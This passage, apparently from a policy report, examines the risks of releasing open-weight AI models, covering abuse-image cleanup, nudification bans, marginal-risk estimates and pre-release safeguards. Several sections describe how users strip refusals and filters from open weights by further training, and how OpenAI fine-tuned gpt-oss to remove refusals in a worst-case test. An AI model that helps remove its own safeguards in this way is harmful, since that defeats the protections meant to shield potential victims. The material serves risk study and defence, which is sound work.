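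LAION could not simply delete the bad links and publish the rest. The sites that hosted the list kept a record of every change, so a corrected version would have revealed exactly which links LAION had removed. Anyone with an old copy could also have found them by comparing the two versions. Thiel at first thought the team could find the images and remove them from the list, but he came to believe that such datasets needed to be rebuilt much more thoroughly.

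Removing the images at their source was more effective. The researchers reported the links to child protection organisations in the United States and Canada, which could ask websites to delete the images. LAION-5B contained only links, not image files, so once a website deleted an image, the link to it stopped working in every copy of the dataset. People who had already downloaded the images still had them. Model weights do not rely on links, so deleting images online does not disable them.

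LAION published a cleaned version of its dataset in August 2024, as 404 Media (2024) reported. Researchers could again work with a large open collection and train new models without the known abuse images, but the cleaning did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5, which had already been trained.

### Laws against images and tools

Since developers could not withdraw the model, governments turned to the people who misused it and the businesses that helped them. Realistic AI-generated sexual images of children were already illegal in Britain under a 1978 law, which covers anything that looks like an indecent photograph of a child. But in 2023 the IWF still described the legal status of the files used to make them as complicated. In February 2025 the British government proposed to criminalise making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator to produce such images.

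Making possession an offence comes closer to a recall than anything a developer can do, because it gives people who hold a harmful file a reason to delete it. The offence applies only to tools for making abuse images, so people could keep the general model. The police would also have to find the files, which is difficult if the owner never shares them.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The act does not regulate the software used to make the images.

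### The European ban of December 2026

The European Union went further, amending its AI Act to ban certain AI systems from 2 December 2026. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which alter photographs of clothed people to make them appear naked. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that nobody may place the banned systems on the EU market, put them into service or use them there.

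The ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material and those that make realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it also applies to services that lack sufficient protection against such misuse and people who deliberately use AI for it. The ban does not affect legal nudity. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

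A general image model is therefore not illegal just because someone could misuse it. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority said that the rules concern a system's purpose and use and do not prohibit the technology, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026). The requirement for safeguards is easier to apply to a website than to downloadable weights, since users can switch off a filter that runs on their own computer, such as Stable Diffusion's original safety classifier. The AI Act also exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties it places on users. If that exemption extends to the new ban, someone who misuses an old copy of the model at home would be subject mainly to national criminal law.

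UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying a Politico report, says that lawmakers acted after xAI's hosted chatbot Grok briefly let users make sexualised images of real people. xAI's control of the model had not prevented the harm, but it did allow the company to restrict the feature.

On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps from spreading through their services. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said that removing images after the harm had happened was far from enough, according to *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală*, a Romanian news article.

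Enforcement had hardly begun. The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to UA.News. The EU's AI Office and national authorities share responsibility for enforcing the ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their authorities, fifteen months after the deadline. The Commission's guidelines on applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

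## Whether withholding the weights would have changed the outcome

Judging the 2022 releases means comparing what happened with what would probably have happened if the developers had kept the weights. People used Stable Diffusion's weights for harm that its makers could not stop, but this does not show how much harm the release caused. Some of those people would have used other software, and another developer might have released a similar model a few months later. Some of the benefits might also have come without the releases, since researchers might have made some of their discoveries through an API.

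### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed a procedure for estimating a release's marginal risk, the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. They based it on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. For each kind of misuse, an analyst should:

1. identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources
2. describe how much of this harm already happens without open models
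3. describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws
4. look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those existing risks and defences
5. consider how easily people could develop new defences, perhaps with the help of the same models
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Whether withholding the weights would have changed the outcome depends on what the release is compared with. A developer choosing between public weights and an API should compare the release with the API, whose safeguards may also fail. Someone asking what language models add in general should compare them with a web search. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous viruses, but so can public websites. Kapoor and colleagues cite two experiments from January 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological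 attack, compared with the internet. Those experiments are weak evidence about the much stronger models that followed.

The researchers then checked one earlier study of each of seven kinds of misuse against the six steps.

| Misuse | What the study established | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | Unskilled criminals can leave the writing to a language model | How well email services and operating systems already block such messages |
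| Cyberattacks | Models might help people write malicious software | Who the attackers are, how common such attacks already are, and what closed models or the web offer them |
| Disinformation | Models make propaganda cheaper to write | Whether the propaganda works, and what it costs to distribute |
| Biological weapons | Untrained people might obtain dangerous viruses | What they could learn from the internet, and how well controls on materials work |
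| Voice-cloning scams | Several kinds of criminal could use the technology | A full comparison with closed models and other tools |
| Intimate images | Open models drove the growth of "undressing" services | A comparison with Photoshop and closed models; existing defences |
| Child sexual abuse images | All six steps | None |

Six of the seven studies were incomplete, including the one by Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that these studies were not necessarily wrong, but had not shown that open models increased the risk. An incomplete study leaves the marginal risk unknown, so it is not evidence that the risk is low.

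*Generative ML and CSAM*, a 2023 report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, found that realistic computer-generated pictures made up less than 1 per cent of the abuse material on the forums it examined, and that most computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models. Open weights were therefore the main source of the added harm, which was much smaller than the existing harm.

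### The case of intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. The threat comes mostly from individuals and online groups, who target both public figures and people they know. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years before Stable Diffusion, and by 2020 a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older, simpler methods. Defences were weak because the software ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely. Websites could still remove the images, and the non-profit Stop NCII had begun to coordinate removals in 2021.

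Users could also fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and once someone had shared the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it. The developer of a hosted model can try to block such requests, but users of an open model can easily remove the block. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and the defences poor. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of general image models, some of which ran on an iPhone, but feasible to act against models made for this abuse and against the distribution of the pictures.

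If Stability AI had withheld Stable Diffusion's weights, older tools would still have been available, and another open image model would probably have appeared at some point. Withholding the weights would therefore have delayed the additional harm more than prevented it. A delay of a few months would have spared some victims, but it would not have been long enough for legislation to pass, since the American Take It Down Act came 33 months after Stable Diffusion's release.

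The evidence is much weaker for the language models of 2022. The disinformation study showed that a model could write posts more cheaply, but a propagandist also has to run fake accounts and avoid being blocked. Kapoor and colleagues thought this was likely to cost far more than producing the text. If so, free text from OPT or BLOOM would have reduced the total cost only slightly.

They also judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. When they showed some code with a known flaw to ChatGPT and to Meta's open-weight Llama 2, both models found it. But they assumed that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that more capable models would not greatly change this balance. Both assumptions could turn out to be wrong after a release, when the developer can no longer reverse its decision.

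### When the evidence comes too late

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence that open-weight models are safe, since they come with "no undo button". A developer that offers a model through an API can wait for evidence of harm and then end access, but if it has published the weights, that evidence comes too late to change the decision to release them. Some of the evidence that Kapoor and colleagues look for in the fourth step, such as real incidents, can appear only after a model is released. For intimate images, the evidence became clear only when many people already had the means to make them.

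This is a good objection to releasing a model merely because nobody has proved it dangerous, but a weaker one to the framework, which does not recommend that. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method is not enough to decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits or consider the downsides of withholding the model. They also acknowledge that it covers only known kinds of misuse, not the "unknown unknowns" that are central to the irreversibility argument.

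Experiments before release can also provide some of the evidence. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes how OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The open model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so by this measure OpenAI's release added little to what people could already download.

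The earlier Chinese releases made OpenAI's release look safer, and OpenAI's release may do the same for the next one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a broad consensus that openness should be judged by its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable. If each of ten releases raised the yearly risk of some attack by 5 per cent, the risk would end up 63 per cent higher. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore advises developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each new model.

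### Was replication inevitable?

EleutherAI argued in 2021 that withholding models like GPT-3 was futile because others would build them anyway. The prediction that others would build them was largely correct, as several companies trained models of similar size within about a year and a half of the GPT-3 paper.

It was much less accurate about public access to weights. Ben Cottier, who studied how GPT-3's technology spread, knew of no comparable model whose developer had given outsiders the weights before Meta shared OPT-175B in May 2022, about two years after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-NeoX-20B had come out three months earlier but was much smaller. Two of the companies that built models like GPT-3, Inspur in China and AI21 Labs in Israel, followed OpenAI in offering access through an API. By withholding GPT-3's weights, OpenAI may therefore have kept weights of this class out of circulation for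 about two years, although other companies could have released theirs sooner.

BigScience was already training BLOOM when Meta shared OPT-175B, and it published BLOOM's weights two months later. In August 2022, Tsinghua University gave outsiders wide access to a third model, GLM-130B. If Meta had kept OPT-175B to itself, researchers would have waited about two months for a similar model, and the public would have noticed no difference because it never had official access to OPT-175B. If only BigScience had withheld its model, the difference would probably also have been modest.

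Together, the releases may still have made a significant difference. Each developer could truthfully say that others were about to release something similar, but only because those others had decided to release. If all of them had withheld their weights, as OpenAI had, the two-year interval would have been longer.

The interval for image generators was much shorter. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion three months after Google described Imagen. That interval doesn't measure how long replication takes, because Stable Diffusion's makers were already developing their own method when the Imagen paper appeared. For the same reason, Google's decision to withhold Imagen's weights was unlikely to delay Stable Diffusion.

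Stability AI probably could not have kept Stable Diffusion private on its own. Runway, another of its makers, published version 1.5 itself. Withholding the model would have required its makers to agree. If they had, the effect might have been larger than that of withholding BLOOM, because Stable Diffusion was one of the first image generators of its kind to become widely available outside research.

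### Cottier's estimates of the delays

Cottier also estimated what would have happened if OpenAI had published the code it used to train GPT-3. His figures therefore measure the effect of withholding code that helps other developers build a model, not the effect of withholding a finished model's weights. He thought each range in the table had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value.

| What OpenAI did | Project affected | Estimated effect | Range |
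|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld the training code | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two months' delay | One to six months |
| Withheld the training code | OPT-175B | Two weeks' delay | One to six weeks |
| Published GPT-3's training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | Two weeks saved | Zero to six weeks |

For GPT-NeoX-20B, Cottier started from EleutherAI's public record of its software, which begins in December 2020. The volunteers worked on the code for more than a year. He reasoned that having GPT-3's code would have saved them a significant part of that time, though they would still have had to adapt it to their own hardware. Most of them also worked far less than full-time, so the work took longer. He expected a smaller effect for Meta, because it had more engineers, they were experienced, and its training log spans only about 11 weeks.

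These are Cottier's informed guesses, and he described himself as highly uncertain about them. They suggest that secrecy slows a volunteer group much more than a large company. A state or company that intended serious harm would probably be closer to Meta in this respect, which supports EleutherAI's view that secrecy is least effective against powerful actors.

EleutherAI also claimed that the GPT-3 paper did nearly all the damage. Cottier estimated that a paper's training settings save someone copying such a model about 8 per cent of the computing cost (range 1 to 20 per cent), or about $440,000 for GPT-3. But the paper's main contribution was to show that the method worked, and Cottier's figures do not measure that.

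### What a delay is worth

A delay is valuable only if it prevents more harm than good, or if somebody uses the time. Suppose that public weights cause harm h and bring benefit b in each month. If a delay lasts D months and preparations during that time prevent a further amount of harm s, its value is

D · (h − b) + s

If the benefits are larger than the harm, a delay is worthwhile only if the preparations make up for the net benefit lost. Two weeks is hardly enough time to study a model, let alone prepare for its misuse. Two months might be enough to test it properly. Two years could be enough to pass a law or develop a detection method, but only if people know what to prepare for.

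The two years between GPT-3 and OPT-175B gave outsiders time to learn a good deal about GPT-3's behaviour through the API, though not about uncontrolled use. They learned much less about Imagen in the three months after its paper, because Google did not let the public use the model.

### Whether one release speeds up the next

Releases can also shorten later delays. EleutherAI had published the Pile, a large collection of training text, and Meta used part of it for OPT-175B. Cottier thought this might have saved Meta more than a week. EleutherAI had itself taken GPT-NeoX-20B's training settings from the GPT-3 paper, because it could not afford to search for good settings at that size. In both cases the help came from data or published methods, not weights.

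Cottier doubted that the weights of OPT-175B or BLOOM would do much to speed up the development of more advanced models. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI already had better models and were limited mainly by computing power and skilled staff. He was 90 per cent confident that code published a year or more after a breakthrough would bring the leading developers' next models forward by no more than a month. He expected a somewhat clearer effect on the use of existing models, estimating that access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would bring progress on particular language tasks forward by about half a month, with a range from zero to two months.

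These estimates leave out competition. A company may release weights because a rival has done so and developers are starting to build on the rival's model. This pressure could matter more than any technical help, but it is harder to measure. Cottier's reasoning also applies mainly to models that lag well behind the best closed ones. If an open model is close to the frontier, its weights may contain something the leading developers lack.

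### What researchers did with the weights

Kapoor and colleagues list eleven examples of research that relied on open models such as GPT-2, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, BLOOM and Llama 2. In one, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) developed a way to watermark a language model's output. A text watermark is a slight bias in word choice that software can later detect. To add it, researchers have to influence how the model chooses each word, which they cannot do if they receive only finished text. A developer could give them this control through an API without releasing the weights.

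Interpretability research needs deeper access because researchers must examine the model's internal calculations, although they could do so on the developer's computers. Wang and colleagues (2022), another of the examples, explained how parts of the smallest version of GPT-2 work together to identify the indirect object of a sentence. Their study did not need any of the 2022 releases, because that model's weights had been public since 2019.

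Some other work depended directly on the 2022 models. The table shows whether that work could have used hosted access, in which the weights stay on the developer's computers, instead of released weights.

| Finding or method | Model | Could hosted access have produced it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered 109 training pictures | Stable Diffusion | Yes, if the developer allowed 175 million test pictures and free publication |
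| ControlNet, which lets users control a picture's layout | Stable Diffusion | Probably, if the developer let researchers copy and train parts of the model |
| FlexGen, which ran a very large model on one graphics processor | OPT-175B | No, but approved researchers could do it with a private copy |
| Petals, which shared a model among volunteers' computers | BLOOM | No, because the volunteers needed the weights |

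The recovery of training pictures is the best example of a finding about bias, privacy or safety that did not strictly need the weights. The same researchers also tested the unreleased Imagen, but some of them worked at Google, and an outside team would have needed the company's permission to run a large test that might embarrass it. Petals is the clearest case for public weights, though its purpose was to make a large model easier to use, not to find its faults.

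Hosted access could therefore have replaced release for much of this research, but developers offered little such access in 2022. It would be unfair to discount the benefits of release by what an ideal research programme might have achieved if no developer was going to run one. Kapoor and colleagues add that safety filters on closed models can make some studies impossible, such as simulations of online discussions that include toxic comments.

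Cottier expected access to the weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM to at least double the number of relevant studies, regardless of their quality. He also thought an API was enough for much of the research on models' behaviour, because GPT-3 and its imitators were fairly similar.

The largest models may add less to research than their size suggests. A commenter on the 2025 essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* observed that AI safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models, preferring versions with 8 or 32 billion parameters, which are easier to run. The author agreed that the benefit was uncertain but expected researchers to move to somewhat larger models. If the commenter is right, developers could provide much of the research benefit by releasing small models, as Meta did with most of the OPT family.

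### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

Open-weight models, which were two years behind closed ones in GPT-3's time, are now only a few months behind. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier measured the gap at three months and 7 points, so it had widened slightly.

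These figures are rough. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, but the margins of error overlap. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, notes that such indexes test models in simple, standard set-ups rather than with the specialised software that programmers use. Developers can also train their models to do well on public tests, which may make the gap look smaller than it is.

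*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that the gap remains large on the hardest tasks. The Decoder reported that Moonshot AI's newer Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but was far behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Epoch AI and AISI both put the gap well below a year, but they disagree somewhat about whether it is growing or shrinking, partly because they measure different abilities over different periods.

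The case for withholding a single model is weaker if an open model will match it in four to seven months, because its developer can keep the ability from the public for only that long. The Decoder adds that open models are much cheaper to run, so people who want such an ability may soon be able to find and afford it.

The same gap makes each open release more serious. The best open models of 2022 reproduced abilities that the public had been using through OpenAI's API for nearly two years. When an open model is four months behind, companies and governments have had little time to study its abilities, and AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack. EleutherAI's argument that GPT-3 had existed for some time without a catastrophe would be much weaker after four months.

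Developers also influence the length of the gap, which is short because several well-funded companies, many of them Chinese, keep publishing their best weights. Little would change if one company stopped, but an agreement among them to stop could lengthen the gap considerably. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, recommends matching the strictness of testing to how close a release is to the closed frontier, from light checks for models well below it to the most thorough testing for any that exceed it.

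The possible stakes are also higher than in 2022. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year on average. Most of that figure comes from a small added chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, and the essay calls the estimate very uncertain. It still concludes that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because safety research on them could reduce the even larger risk of humans losing control of future AI systems. That conclusion depends on outside researchers having little access to closed models, and the essay says the benefits of releasing the weights would be substantially lower if companies gave safety researchers better access.

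## Safeguards for weights that cannot be recalled

Developers cannot recall a model's weights after release, but they can try to make them safe beforehand. They can keep dangerous knowledge out of the training text, test how harmful the model becomes when someone deliberately alters it, or widen access in steps. These measures address the irreversibility argument only if they still work against people who have the weights and against methods not yet invented.

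### Safeguards that users can remove

Developers of hosted models rely heavily on filters around the model and on training it to refuse harmful requests. Both safeguards are much weaker once the weights are public, because users can switch off a separate filter and remove the refusals by training the model further. Licences do not make up for this. *Beyond the Binary* cites a report that Chinese researchers adapted Meta's Llama for military use, although its licence forbade this.

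Researchers have tried to develop safeguards that survive further training. Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed the results in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026. Developers of these safeguards often report that they withstand thousands of hostile training examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred training steps (updates of the weights). Safeguards that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* called the protective techniques for open-weight models immature overall.

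One likely reason is that safety training hides knowledge in a model without erasing it, so further training can bring the dangerous ability out again.

### Filtering the training text

One way to make released weights safer is to keep the model from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place, so that there is none to suppress later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on knowledge related to biological threats. The team came from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The original idea came from Stella Biderman, who had earlier defended the release of GPT-NeoX-20B.

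The researchers filtered the training text in two stages. First, a program checked each document against a list of terms that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology. This cleared more than 90 per cent of the text. A small classifier then checked whether the remaining documents contained the unwanted knowledge. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed everything the word list had caught, which was 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent as much computing as the training.

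The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered text for comparison. BLOOM is about 25 times as large but was trained on only 366 billion tokens.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gave 46 per cent correct, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing, so a model could score well without any knowledge of biology. The researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder version in which they never showed the model the options together and instead checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. On this version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

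The main experiment tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. The researchers trained the filtered models for up to 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best safeguards added after training.

One of those added safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its processing of harmful topics. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company adapting a model to its business could disable it by accident. Training on the same articles did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

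Filtering did not noticeably weaken the models in other areas. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made the models much worse at using such passages. However, no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both further training and information in the prompt.

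O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who can find the right text for a model could also read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring about novices, who may need help finding and understanding the text. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

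Ten thousand steps also took little computing. The attack ran for about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. O'Brien and colleagues expect the shortage of good training material to be a greater obstacle than computing. The research data and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. They did not test how much material an attacker would need.

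Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, and roughly halved the text from several biology data sets. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved the biology data. Whether a filter works may depend on details that developers rarely publish. A filter may also have to be very thorough, since BLOOM learned some Thai from traces of the language in its training text.

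Filtering the training data is probably the best available answer to the irreversibility argument when a developer knows what to remove. It offers much less protection against dangers that nobody has foreseen, because the developer has to choose what to filter before training, when it knows even less than on the day of release. Some knowledge, such as how to find flaws in software, is also useful to both attackers and defenders. Filtering also has to happen before the first release. By version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion it was too late, because earlier weights were already public.

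### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can also test how much harm the model could be made to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models it was about to release. Using OpenAI's own training methods, the researchers played the part of an attacker who had expert skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but could not train such a model from scratch.

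The team produced a version of the model that no longer refused requests. They trained it further on specialist biology questions, which it answered with a web browser, and on 264 cybersecurity challenges of the "capture the flag" type, in which the solver exploits a deliberate weakness to find hidden text.

The team mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger precautions. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team also compared gpt-oss with the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

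| Test | Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | o3 | One point better on one test, worse on three |
| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | Three open-weight models | Best overall, but often by a small or uncertain margin |
| Biology, four tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | o3 | About the same on average |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio | DeepSeek R1 with a browser | About 3 to 5 points better |
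| Professional hacking challenges | o3 | Worse |
| Attacks on simulated networks | o3 | Both at zero unless given hints |

Much of the improvement in biology came from the browser and from the model no longer refusing. In cybersecurity, the extra training hardly helped. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to open models' biological abilities but would not advance them substantially. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field.

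The comparison with other open models probably overstated gpt-oss's relative danger, because the team did not give those models the same hostile training. The researchers also warned against relying on such comparisons alone, because small increases can add up over many releases.

### An outside review of the test

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method under a non-disclosure agreement. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Readers can therefore see how the altered model compared with o3 but not how close it came to those thresholds.

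For the review, OpenAI wanted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and it did not ask METR whether to release the weights. The test also left out attackers with more money than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology company that, with no one intending harm, retrains the model extensively for its own research and then publishes the result for others to build on.

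Even so, Casper and colleagues knew of no developer other than OpenAI that had reported tests of this kind before releasing a leading open-weight model.

### A margin for later improvements

OpenAI's test measured what one skilled team could get out of gpt-oss with the methods of mid-2025. Wallace and colleagues themselves list ways to get more, including larger and more varied training data, better tools and further training on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. Techniques not yet invented could also get more out of the model, as step-by-step prompting did with GPT-3 two years after its launch.

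A developer can allow for later gains in a model's abilities by refusing to release any model that comes close to the dangerous level. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that thresholds should include a safety margin because dangerous abilities could arise unexpectedly. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It also promised to set warning levels early enough to leave a buffer between tests.

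That approach suits a hosted model, because the company can add safeguards if a later test goes badly. The developer of an open-weight model can repeat the test, but cannot then add safeguards to the copies people have already downloaded. Its margin therefore has to cover all later improvements, not just those expected before the next test.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that the altered model performs like one trained with a tenth of the computing at which the danger begins, and that better elicitation doubles its effective computing every year. This tenfold margin would last about 3.3 years, because 2 to the power of 3.3 is about 10. A hundredfold margin would last only another 3.3 years, while copies of the weights can last indefinitely. A margin therefore delays the danger, and the value of the delay depends on whether defences improve in that time. Newer models may also have overtaken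 the old one by then, in which case the old weights would add little risk.

Most published frameworks are too vague for outsiders to judge whether a margin is adequate. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, some drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest, at 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most scored close to zero on plans for finding previously unknown risks, which matter most when weights cannot be recalled. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice than its framework suggests.

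### Releasing a model in steps

A developer that releases a model in steps has to predict less, because it can learn from each group of users before admitting the next. *Beyond the Binary*, published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes tiers in which openness increases with the evidence of safety. Most models could remain open. If a frontier model exceeded a set risk level but had clear scientific value, its developer would give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could use the model in a "sandbox", an environment that does not give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier.

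These tiers depend on evidence rather than a fixed waiting period. In 2022 Liang and colleagues suggested both a minimum time for study at each stage and a safety standard. A minimum period achieves little if nobody uses it for testing, but it would at least stop a developer from rushing through the stages because a competitor was about to publish.

Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to add steps before full release. A developer could offer fine-tuning through an API, with deliberately few limits on the training data, to see how people misuse a model they can alter while the developer can still stop them. Another option is to run part of the model on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's, but attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and sending data back and forth slows the model down. Developers could also encrypt the weights in a way that still lets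 a computer run them, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than BLOOM has.

The early steps are reversible only as long as nobody leaks the weights, as people did with Stable Diffusion and LLaMA. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that after the last step, a developer can still slow the spread of a harmful model by ending downloads and offering a safer replacement. The institute's researchers put more trust in measures taken before release, and rate data filtering and audits with full access to the model among the most important.

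### What became of the review board

Nobody appears to have set up the review board that Liang and colleagues proposed in 2022 to help decide who should get access to a model. Developers have made that decision themselves, as Meta did when its staff checked the applications for OPT-175B.

Liang and colleagues had wanted everyone to see when a developer ignored the board's advice, and the review of gpt-oss came close to that. OpenAI published which outside recommendations it had followed and explained why it had rejected others. But a board would have been much more independent. METR had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval, and it removed a reference to an unpublished draft at the company's request. METR also had no say in who would receive the model.

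### Government policy on open weights

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, held a public consultation for the study in 2024, and OpenAI's comment was a response to it. CDT's *Launch of NTIAs Public Consultation Process on Widely Available AI Foundation Model* (2024) records that a speaker at the launch event said models need not be either fully open or fully closed, and warned that closed systems can undermine security too.

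The NTIA's July 2024 report advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models instead of restricting them, and to prepare to act if the evidence changed. This policy follows the logic of marginal risk and has the same weakness, since evidence that a model is dangerous may emerge only after its weights have been released and cannot be recalled. The policy is safest if abilities grow gradually, so that warning signs appear in models that cannot yet do great harm.

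The federal government has favoured open release since 2025. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, which had also introduced reporting requirements for developers of advanced models. In July his administration published its AI Action Plan, which encouraged open-weight models and left the decision to release them to developers. California has made some promises enforceable. Its law SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

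The European Union regulates developers of open models more directly. Its AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they have "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training BLOOM took about 4 × 10²³ operations, or about 4% of that threshold.

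Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce it, whether or not they release the weights. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the code emphasises documentation, safeguards before release, and warnings to the companies that build on the model, because an open model is hard to monitor after release. This approach takes irreversibility more seriously than the NTIA's advice did, because the duties apply while the developer can still decide not to release the weights. The separate European ban on systems for making abusive imagery applies to particular uses, not to open weights in general.

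Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The country's 2023 rules on generative AI cover both open and closed models, but they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. People in Europe and America can download these models whatever their governments require of local developers.

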